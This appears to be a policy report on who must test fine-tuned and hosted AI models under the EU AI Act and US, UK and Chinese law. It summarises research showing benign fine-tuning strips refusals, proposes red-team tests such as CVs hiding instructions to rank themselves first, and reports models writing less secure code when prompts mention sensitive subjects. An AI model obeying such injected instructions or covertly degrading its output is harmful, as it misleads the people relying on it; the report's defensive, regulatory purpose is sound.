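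Cursor's well-known model Composer 2 exceeds the compute threshold at which a modifier becomes the provider. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, launched it in March 2026 without naming the model it had started from. Within hours a developer found from Cursor's network traffic that it was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported a Cursor executive's estimate that about a quarter of the total compute came from Kimi and the rest from Cursor's own training. Cursor therefore used about three times the original compute, or nine times the threshold. The Commission might not count all of Cursor's compute, but Cursor would exceed the threshold even if only an eighth of it counted.

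Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the next version also builds on Kimi K2.5, but Cursor has since gone further in changing the base model. In *Model Drop*, handyai (2026) puts Cursor's share of the new version's total compute at 85%.

Cursor is probably the provider of Composer 2 if it offers the model in the EU, though it could argue that a coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model as specialised entirely in coding, but also mentions answering questions and writing plans among its uses. The Commission counts code as a kind of text, and Hacker and Holweg consider coding models general-purpose because almost every sector uses code.

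Composer 2 may also have systemic risk. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so the estimate of training compute should count only those 32 billion. On that basis, Composer 2's total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot trained Kimi on more than about 13 trillion tokens.

According to a Moonshot post quoted by Willison (2026), Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI's hosted training and inference platform, under a commercial agreement. If Fireworks held the weights during training, footnote 12 gives some reason to treat Fireworks as the modifier. But the case for treating Cursor as the provider is much stronger, because Cursor designed the training and sells the result under its own name. A host that trains models on this scale for customers should still agree with them in writing on who controls the weights, and record the compute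 each job uses.

A host that offers fine-tuning is also well placed to check the result, because it has the original model, the customer's data and the new version. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes giving all three to an AI agent, which rates the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. Its checks include whether the new version still refuses harmful requests, whether any harmful answers are specific enough to be useful, and whether bad behaviour has spread to other subjects.

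*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes a different option, a law requiring the original developer to prevent customers from fine-tuning with more than a certain amount of compute. This could work where the developer controls access to the model, but not for open-weight models.

### Small changes can weaken safety

The one-third test uses computation to measure how much a model has changed, which is often a poor guide to changes in safety. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards while using a tiny fraction of the original training compute. In the worked example, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would use less than 0.0001% of that compute.

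Researchers now treat this effect as well established. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) used the drop in safety after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless datasets as its baseline and compared methods of preventing it. The five datasets covered sentiment analysis, school mathematics, news topics, general instructions and medical questions. The medical questions resemble the data that the symptom app's fine-tuners would use.

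The models in *SafeTune* (2026) also refused harmful requests less often after fine-tuning. Those tests mostly used a method that trains only a small number of added parameters, and the results may differ for longer training or training that changes more of the model.

The largest recent figure comes from models that process speech and other sound. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three such models with four harmless datasets and two safety benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from less than 10% to as much as 87.12%. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers had selected the harmless recordings most likely to cause damage, and a random sample would probably have caused less. But a company choosing data for its own purposes cannot easily tell whether that data is damaging.

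Both the content and the format of fine-tuning data can affect a model's safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which a Llama 2 chat model became less safe after training on school mathematics problems. In other experiments, examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting reduced safety the most. The study also found that safety evaluations become less consistent after fine-tuning, so a single test of a modified model may be misleading.

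One explanation, from research reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply and a small share of the parameters, which later training can easily disturb. Work cited in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) has shown that people can also remove a model's safeguards deliberately and at low cost.

No one knows how many of the fine-tuned models on hubs have this problem. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) came closest to a survey of real uploads. It started with about 2,700 models derived from four small originals on Hugging Face, filtered them to about 1,300, and used a language model to check whether their documentation described the task, method, data and safety. It then tested 14 models from two families. The researchers favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their sample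 cannot show how common the problem is.

A host should not assume that the original developer's safety results still hold for a fine-tuned version, however small the change. *SafeTune* describes the company that did the fine-tuning as best placed to measure and repair any loss of safety, but under the AI Act that company will almost never be the model's provider.

The Commission has two replies to this kind of objection. First, the compute figure is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the change was significant, so a small modification that greatly increased systemic risk could still make its author the provider. Second, the rule is meant for the future. The Commission accepts that few modifications now reach the compute threshold, expects more to as companies use more compute, and may change its approach. A spokesperson told The Stack that companies making small modifications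 "should not be unduly burdened", since many European businesses adapt existing models instead of building their own.

The first reply is weaker in practice than in theory. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that reads this has no reason to consider the underlying test. The guidelines also do not settle whether losing refusals counts as a significant change in systemic risk. The second reply does not address the problem, because more compute in future will not bring today's small but harmful changes within the rule. The concern about burdens is more persuasive, given how many modified models the hubs hold.

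Lowering the threshold at which someone who modifies a model becomes its provider would have a limited effect on safety. Most models have no systemic risk, so the new provider would have to supply documentation but not run tests. The threshold affects testing duties mainly for systemic-risk models. Even for those, the Commission's reasoning implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes and should allow for them in its own risk assessment.

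Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what could go wrong because of the change. A modifier would become the provider if either test showed a major change. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not, however little compute it took. They also want the developer to test the original model on standard benchmarks and the modifier to test the new version in its intended setting. The proposal would catch many cases that the present rule misses, but a review based on foresight could still miss harmless-looking data that weakens refusals, and it would be less predictable than a compute threshold.

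Another approach is to measure the change in behaviour directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, suggest scoring the original and modified models on a set of broad capabilities. If the scores for capability i are O_i and M_i, the distance between the models is

d = Σ |O_i − M_i|

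and a model far enough from its original would count as new. Unlike compute, this measure also works for quantisation. Successive changes add up if they push each capability in the same direction, so it could help with chains of small modifications too. The study leaves the threshold to policymakers.

The distance would still miss many of the safety losses described above. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. A model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests may score the same as before on every capability. They suggest adding a profile of propensities to the comparison but leave its design to future work.

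## What companies that build hosted models into products must test

The AI Act's rules for systems affect a company that builds someone else's model into a product much more than its rules for models do. The company is normally the provider of the product, and if the Act classifies the product as a high-risk AI system, the company has to test it, regardless of who trained the model or how little the company changed the model. The rules for models, including the one-third test, rarely affect such a company.

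### Which products are high-risk

Article 6 of the Act makes a system high-risk in two situations. The first is when the system is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The symptom app, for example, would be high-risk if medical device law required such an assessment. The second is when the system's purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

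The Digital Omnibus postponed the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. That cut-off was also the original start date for Annex III uses, so the Omnibus may have moved it too.

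The Commission released the draft for consultation in May 2026, and even the final version will not be binding. Most of its general part concerns a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the system as high-risk. Excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider encourages them in its examples or marketing. For example, if a cloud company forbids the use of its own chatbot in hiring but shows it ranking CVs on the product page, the Commission would consider the chatbot a high-risk system and the company its provider.

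The draft covers systems only, so a catalogue's description of a bare model cannot make that model high-risk.

### How a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system

Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the 2024 text of the article that moves a provider's duties from one company to another. A distributor, an importer, a deployer (an organisation that uses a system in its work) or any other third party becomes the provider if it does one of the following:

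- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that is already on the market, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

All three can apply to a host. For example, a cloud company that relabels another firm's recruitment tool takes on the provider's duties. Under a separate rule for products such as machinery, the manufacturer is the provider of any AI safety component that reaches the market under the manufacturer's name.

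A company can change an AI system's purpose without any technical work, so it may not notice the change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes an employer that gives all its staff a general assistant. HR staff start using it to summarise CVs, and then to compare candidates. It is unclear at what point, if any, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. AI agents make the question harder because they may start high-risk tasks that nobody assigned.

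### What suppliers owe the new provider

When a company takes over as provider of a system, the original provider loses that role for the system but must give the new provider the necessary information, reasonable technical access and other assistance. This applies especially to the conformity assessment, in which a provider demonstrates that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one.

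The 2024 text also imposes a wider duty on the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, tool, service, component or process for it. They must make a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. Recital 88, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 88*, mentions suppliers involved in training, testing and evaluating models and in integrating them into software.

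This is the Act's most direct requirement for a host that is not a provider. A cloud company that runs the model behind a recruitment tool seems to supply a service in this sense, and so does an inference reseller. It is less clear whether an open hub does, because it only stores a file and may never learn who built a product with it.

Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components do not need such an agreement, but this exception does not cover general-purpose AI models. Alibaba could therefore need an agreement with a company that builds a high-risk system on Qwen, even if the open-source exemption from Article 53 means it does not have to give that company documentation. The 2024 wording does not specify how a developer should reach agreements with companies that download its weights without contacting it.

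Schnurr points out another inconsistency. A supplier that forbids high-risk uses is exempt from the duty to help a new provider, but the rule on written agreements has no matching exemption. It is unclear whether such a supplier still has to cooperate if someone builds its system into a high-risk product anyway.

The Digital Omnibus has since changed this part of Article 25. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the final deal, the new text requires more structured cooperation in contracts and daily operations. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that Parliament's negotiators wanted to extend the duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. Companies negotiating supply contracts should work from the amended article, since many copies online still show the 2024 version.

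### A chat model that ranks job applicants

Suppose a firm takes a general chat model from a cloud catalogue, writes a prompt that combines a job description with a batch of CVs, and sells the result to employers as a tool that produces a ranked shortlist. Schnurr uses nearly the same example.

Recruitment is an Annex III use, so the tool is high-risk. If the firm started with a finished chat system, it becomes the provider by changing that system's purpose. If it started with a bare model, it is the provider because it built the system and sells it under its own name. The Act lets a provider classify some preparatory tools as not high-risk, but the firm would have a weak case for this exemption because its tool ranks people, even if a person makes the final decision. National authorities can also overrule the firm's classification.

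High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The table lists tests that would be reasonable evidence that this tool meets them, and the help the firm needs for each test.

| Requirement | Test of the tool | Needed from the developer | Needed from the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Try to make it fail, for example with a CV that hides an instruction to rank it first | Known weaknesses; results of adversarial tests | Which filters run by default |
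| Data governance | Submit pairs of CVs that differ only in signs of sex, age or origin, and compare the rankings | Languages and sources in the training data; results of bias tests | Nothing specific |
| Accuracy | Compare its rankings with those of experienced recruiters, for each type of job | Known limits on similar tasks | Exact version and numerical precision |
| Robustness | Submit the same CVs in another order or layout, and repeat after every update | Notice of what each new version changes | A fixed version, or notice before a change |
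| Human oversight | Insert wrong rankings and count how many the recruiters correct | Nothing specific | Logs, if the host keeps them |

The firm then has to document the results, give employers instructions for use, complete the conformity assessment and register the tool in an EU database. It does not have to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and if anyone has that duty, it is the model's provider.

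If the developer withholds documents it owes under Article 53, the firm can complain to the AI Office. If the developer is exempt from that duty, the firm must rely on Article 25, which protects trade secrets and so gives a reluctant supplier a reason to withhold information. Article 25 also allows the AI Office to publish free template contract terms, but suppliers do not have to accept them.

If the supplier refuses to help, the firm can still run every test in the table on the finished tool, but it will have more trouble explaining a bad result and cannot be sure that the host will serve the same model next month. If the weights are open, the firm can prevent unexpected changes by running its own copy on a rented machine. If they are closed and the host will not commit to a version or to giving notice of changes, the firm should find another host before it builds the product. A supplier's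 refusal does not change the requirements, and a firm that cannot show that it meets them cannot lawfully sell the tool in the EU.

### When an update calls for new tests

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system needs a new assessment. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, the company does not have to repeat tests of anything the change does not affect.

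Schnurr applies this definition to a retailer that bought a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. This is less clear if the retailer only extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the score needed for the shortlist.

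In another version of the case, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, and accuracy changes considerably. Whether the change is substantial depends on what the original assessment allowed for. Providers therefore have a reason to plan for a wide range of changes at the start, and so to test more before launch and less afterwards.

The same question arises when the host makes the change. If a reseller starts serving a more heavily quantised copy of the model under the same name, the screening firm's tool may no longer perform as it did in the assessment, and the firm may not know. Schnurr finds that the Act largely does not specify who must notify whom about changes. A company that modifies a system appears to have no direct duty to inform the original provider.

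The test for systems is broader than the one-third test for models. Schnurr suggests that the official guidelines should consider changes to system prompts, connected tools, filters and human oversight, as well as to weights. A company that turned off a filter could then need a new assessment even if it had done no training.

Schnurr also proposes lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those regulators already use for medical software. Another idea is to check periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial one. Schnurr acknowledges the cost of such a check, and objects to any reading so broad that companies stop improving their products for fear of a new assessment. That concern is fair for routine retraining, but less so for a change of model, which can invalidate the results of every test the firm has run.

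A companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), covers how companies share information. CERRE, the Brussels think tank that published both papers, summarises the proposals in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The provider of a high-risk system may not be able to identify all its suppliers, let alone sign contracts with them. CERRE therefore proposes passing information through existing contracts. Some of it would be public, some would be confidential, and the most sensitive part would go only to regulators.

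In the screening case, the cloud company would collect the developer's test results and pass them on, which suits a catalogue that has contracts with both the developer and the firm using the model. The proposal would help much less with weights from an open hub, where the firm often has no contract and must rely on what the developer chose to publish. Microsoft, which runs one of the largest catalogues, is among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, although Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions.

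In its May draft, the Commission announced separate guidelines on Article 25, and the AI Office was working on guidance about substantial modification. Neither had appeared by late June 2026.

### What Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere disclosed

There is little public evidence of what integrators test when no law requires it. One source is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026. It examines the use of Chinese open-weight models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

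The committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and to DoorDash in July. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that they asked which models the companies used, why they chose them and about any contact with the developers. The request to DoorDash covered every Chinese model the company had evaluated or used since January 2025, including in development and testing, according to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. All three companies supplied documents and briefed staff. The committees also reviewed internal evaluation records, received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics.

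Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told the committees that it had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so it probably has no contractual right to anyone's test results.

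DoorDash gave the most detail about how it selects models. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and it had approved and deployed 25 model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. HaystackID reports that DoorDash's code reviewer sends simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5. DoorDash therefore has some approval process and compares models by ability, but these details don't show whether it tests for harmful behaviour.

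Anysphere told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models. Its stated reason was "geopolitical risk" rather than a test result (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*).

No safety results from any of the three companies appear in the accounts by IANS, Smalley (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026) or Bot Mutiny (*Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). The companies may well have run safety tests, since the committees saw evaluation records. But the inquiry was mainly about other matters. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), lists the models' origin, data and training, possible copying from American models, and how companies acquire them.

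The committees argue that ordinary evaluations can miss important differences in behaviour. Bot Mutiny describes one of their examples, in which independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject. An integrator that tests a coding assistant only on typical programming tasks would not discover this.

The Republican chairmen of both committees present the issue as a contest with China and compare the models to Huawei's network equipment. They chose three companies, all of which use Chinese models, so their report cannot show whether companies that use American models test more carefully. Some of the dangers they describe, such as people renaming a model or removing its safeguards, apply to open-weight models from any country.

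Their recommendations on identifying which models are running are useful whatever a model's origin. They propose a standard for recording where a model comes from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would have shown Cursor's customers that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. To show whether anyone had tested Composer 2 after Cursor trained it further, the standard would also have to require test results for each version.

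The Trump administration has considered a narrower measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Sources told Reuters that the measure was meant to discourage reliance on the models without imposing new restrictions (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). In November, it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

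## Other laws and guidance that address hosting platforms

From 1 January 2027, California will regulate sites that offer model weights for download. The AI Act's model rules do not regulate these sites. Other laws apply to hosts less directly, usually because of what a model produces or what the host knows about it. The table shows how each rule affects a host that did not develop the model.

| Rule | Effect on the host |
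|---|---|
| California's AB 853 | Forbids knowingly distributing generators that lack required disclosures |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | None, because the duties fall on developers |
| EU ban on sexual-image generators | Forbids certain systems; reaches a hub mainly if it runs one |
| EU Digital Services Act | Requires a response to notices, but no testing |
| UK offence on child-abuse image generators | Forbids possession and supply; allows authorised testing |
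| China's rules for generative AI services | Require testing if the host serves a model to the public |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No separate duties for download hubs |
| NIST and Partnership on AI guidance | Voluntary recommendations |

### California's ban on hosting unmarked generators

The California AI Transparency Act requires companies to mark the images, video and audio that their AI systems produce. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended the Act to hosting platforms, which it defines as sites or apps from which people can download "the source code or model weights [of] a generative artificial intelligence system". The definition requires a California resident to be involved and applies whether or not anyone pays.

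The grammar doesn't make clear whether the resident is the person who downloads the system or the person who made it. Mayer Brown (2025) interprets it as the downloader, which makes more sense in a law meant to protect Californians from unmarked content.

The definition of a covered provider has no minimum size. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, an August 2026 blog post, points out that it includes a project's release page or a university's mirror as well as Hugging Face. A cloud catalogue is covered for the models whose weights customers can download, but an inference reseller that only runs models is not covered because its customers cannot download anything.

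The original proposal was much broader than the final law, which covers only downloads and only knowing distribution. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), the May 2025 draft covered any website that made a generative system available for use, which would have included resellers and cloud services. It also banned hosting an unmarked system, whether or not the host knew about it.

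### The 2026 amendments

California amended the Act twice on 30 September 2026. Neither amendment changed the ban that applies to hosts, but SB 1000 greatly increased the number of models the ban affects. The marking rules previously applied only to developers whose systems had more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that they now apply to anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California, and that this change took effect immediately. Someone who fine-tunes an image model and uploads the result to a public hub is therefore probably covered, however few people use it.

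SB 1000 also changed what developers must disclose. They no longer have to offer users a visible label. The remaining requirement is a latent disclosure, a machine-readable mark that people do not normally notice. Under the final text, published by CalMatters, it must give:

- the developer's name
- the system's name and version
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it.

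The mark must be very hard to remove and must follow widely recognised industry standards. These requirements apply only as far as technically feasible.

That qualification is especially important for open-weight models, because anyone who has the files can delete the step that adds the mark. The August blog post argues that either the qualification excuses open models almost entirely or nobody can lawfully publish them in California. A reasonable reading between these is that developers must include a working marking step in the software they publish, but do not breach the Act merely because a downloader can remove it. The Act does not settle the question. The legislature knew the technology was immature, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) includes a statement from the bill's author that some marks cannot yet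 survive deliberate attacks or even file compression.

Before the final amendments, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs asked for changes to a rule that would have required developers to revoke licences. The rule conflicted with open-source licences, which are meant to be irrevocable. Under the final version, if a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified a system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to either end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and offering it, and to report which it did.

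This could affect a reseller that the host ban does not cover. If the reseller licenses an image model and removes the marking step to make the model run faster, the developer may have to send the reseller a notice. The developer does not have to look for such changes.

The second amendment, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), applies to large online platforms, which include social media and file-sharing sites with more than 2 million monthly users. From January 2027, these platforms must detect provenance data (information about where content came from) and show it to users. A model hub that also publishes users' images might qualify as a large online platform. The duties cover the images but do not require the hub to test the models that made them.

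### What "knowingly" demands

The Act does not define "knowingly". On an ordinary reading, a host breaks the law if it offers a particular system that it knows does not add the required marks. The host probably does not need to know that doing so is illegal. The legislature added the word to an earlier draft, so the ban is unlikely to require a host to inspect every upload.

A host could gain this knowledge from a detailed complaint, from a model card that describes the model as unmarked, or from its own staff. It is less clear whether an automated system's record counts if no employee has read it, or whether a court would excuse a host that deliberately avoided finding out. The blog post warns that a company's knowledge depends on its internal processes, and that someone else may describe those processes in court.

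AB 853 gives hosts a reason not to test. A hub that checks 10,000 image models and finds 4,000 without marks has to remove or fix them, but it can argue that it did not know about them if it never checked. The law does not protect hosts that test voluntarily.

The state attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for a penalty of $5,000 per violation. For developers, large online platforms and camera makers, each day counts as a separate violation. This daily rule does not mention hosting platforms, so it is uncertain whether their violations are counted by model, by download or in some other way. If each model counts once, knowingly hosting 1,000 unmarked models could cost a platform $5 million.

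### What a hub with millions of models would have to check

No hub has to check all its models under this law, but one that wanted to be sure would need to take several steps.

It would first exclude models that generate no images, video or audio. The Act's definition of a generative system includes text generators, but its marking requirement does not cover text, so hosting an unmarked language model should not be a violation. This step would exclude the fine-tuned Qwen model behind the symptom app.

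For the rest, the hub would have to find out how each model's output is marked. A developer can train some kinds of watermark into the weights, but often separate software adds the mark after the model has produced an image. In that case, the hub cannot tell from the weights alone whether the system complies and has to examine the accompanying code. Many uploads are small add-ons that modify another model and contain no such code, and it is unclear whether each of these counts as a "system".

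The hub would then generate sample content and check it for the mark with a detection tool. The computing would be manageable. If a test took five minutes, Hugging Face's roughly 2,500 new models a day would need about 208 machine-hours a day, or nine machines running continuously, even if every model were an image generator. Testing the 3 million existing models would take 250,000 machine-hours. It would be harder to run each upload with the settings its author intended and to find the right detection tool, because developers can use different ones.

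Finally, the hub would have to repeat the test when an uploader changed the files, since a new version may drop the mark.

Platforms are more likely to require uploaders to declare whether their models add the disclosures, to remove models whose uploaders answer no, and to investigate complaints. The blog post predicts declarations, automatic filters or blocking of Californian visitors, and regards all three as bad outcomes. Declarations seem the least harmful, although they are only as reliable as the uploaders. None of these measures would show whether a model is dangerous, because an image generator that adds disclosures can still produce abuse material, and one that doesn't may be harmless.

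The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, objected in 2025 that AB 853 would take effect before the tools for complying with it were widely available. The objection is stronger now that the marking rules cover hobbyists as well as large companies.

### State laws on frontier developers

Three states have laws on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. All three use a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and impose their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally defined large developers by compute, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* reports that the state changed to a revenue test.

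Offering a frontier model does not by itself make a host a developer under New York's RAISE Act or California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets the RAISE Act as excluding companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other companies' models. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model or starts its training.

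The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Every host of such a model does this, but the duties that come with deployment apply only to the frontier developer, meaning whoever trained the model or initiated its training. A large cloud company that trains its own frontier models therefore has these duties for those models, but not for others in its catalogue.

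Fine-tuners are a harder case because New York and Illinois use the same running total of compute as California. New York's total includes compute from fine-tuning and other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

Suppose that one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and another fine-tunes it with 10^20. The fine-tuned model is above the threshold if the original compute counts, so the second company has trained a frontier model on a broad reading of the definition. A narrower reading requires a company to use enough compute itself to meet the threshold. The California and Illinois definitions support the narrower reading because they link the developer to the computing power used for training. The narrower reading is also more sensible,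 since the broad one would give a hobbyist some of the duties of a frontier laboratory.

Few open-weight models are near the threshold of 10^26 operations. Kimi K2.5, which Cursor trained further, would need about 520 trillion tokens of training to reach it, counting training by both its original developer and Cursor.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents differ:

| Law | In force | Deadline for frontier developers |
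|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours in the pre-passage text if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that New York's final law kept the 72-hour rule, and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the same period for the signed Illinois law. Under the Illinois text, the period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

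A reseller that discovers someone using a frontier model to plan an attack has no duty to report it under these laws, even though the reseller may have the only logs. If the reseller tells the developer, the developer's reporting deadline may start to run. Illinois also planned a reporting channel for the public, which a host could use.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which California and New York do not. The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law, including whether it follows its own safety framework, but does not test the copies of models that hosts serve.

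### The EU ban on sexual-image generators

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Digital Omnibus added the ban to Article 5, which lists prohibited practices. Breaching that article can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Researchers have found models made for this purpose on open hubs, but the ban does not clearly cover a hub that only stores them. Article 5 applies to AI systems, and a file of weights is normally a model rather than a system. It is also usually the uploader, not the hub, who first places the model on the market. The ban much more clearly covers a person who combines the weights with an interface and offers the result as an app.

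A hub that lets visitors generate images on its own site is offering a system and may be its provider, so it cannot argue that it merely stores files. Article 5 does not prescribe a test for hosts, but a company that runs an image generator for European users has a strong reason to check that its safeguards block these images. If a user builds the app and the hub only supplies the server, the user is more likely to be the provider, and the hub's legal position depends mainly on the Digital Services Act.

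### Notices under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's general law on online intermediaries. A service that stores material for its users is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. Article 8 prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store or to search for illegal activity. The AI Act leaves these rules in place, so a hub can rely on them for models that users upload.

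Under Article 16, a hub must let anyone report illegal content electronically. A report should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location. If a careful host could recognise from the report that the content is illegal, without detailed legal analysis, the hub counts as knowing about it. Article 16 sets no fixed deadline for acting.

A model card that advertises a tool for making fake nude images of classmates would probably meet this standard. A complaint that a general image model could make such images with the right prompt might not, because the host would have to test the model and then make a legal judgment.

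The law applies only to illegal content. If a researcher reports that a fine-tuned language model no longer refuses to explain how to make explosives, the hub does not have to remove it unless offering the model is illegal under EU or national law.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, well below that threshold, although the legal count includes visitors without accounts.

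Article 7 is more favourable to testing than California's law. A host does not lose its protection just because it investigates its content voluntarily and in good faith, but it still has to act on anything illegal it finds.

### Child-abuse image generators in the UK

The UK's Crime and Policing legislation makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence covers an image model fine-tuned for this purpose, but it does not cover a general image model merely because someone could misuse it.

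Testing whether an image model can generate child abuse images has long been risky, because creating such an image is a crime even when the aim is to make the model safer. In November 2025, the government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests. The proposal would not require hosts to test. A hub without authorisation should not try to generate the images, but it can look for warning signs in model names, descriptions and training data, and pass suspicious files to a body that is allowed to examine them.

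Hubs that let users share content also have duties under the UK's Online Safety Act, including assessing the risk that people will encounter illegal content on the site. Civitai blocked British visitors in July 2025 instead of complying. Blocking a country's visitors can remove a hub's legal exposure there, but the models remain available elsewhere.

### China and South Korea

China comes closest to requiring hosts to test models. Its 2023 rules cover anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in China, including through an API, even if someone else trained the model. A company that sells the public access to another developer's model is therefore responsible for that service. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator.

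In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements that set pass marks for such assessments. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse. The tests cover discrimination and privacy, but political content is a major part of them, so a pass is weak evidence that a model would refuse to help with a cyberattack.

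The rules treat a hub that only offers weights differently, because it does not provide a generation service. China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require app stores to ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and to check the documents showing how the apps label that content.

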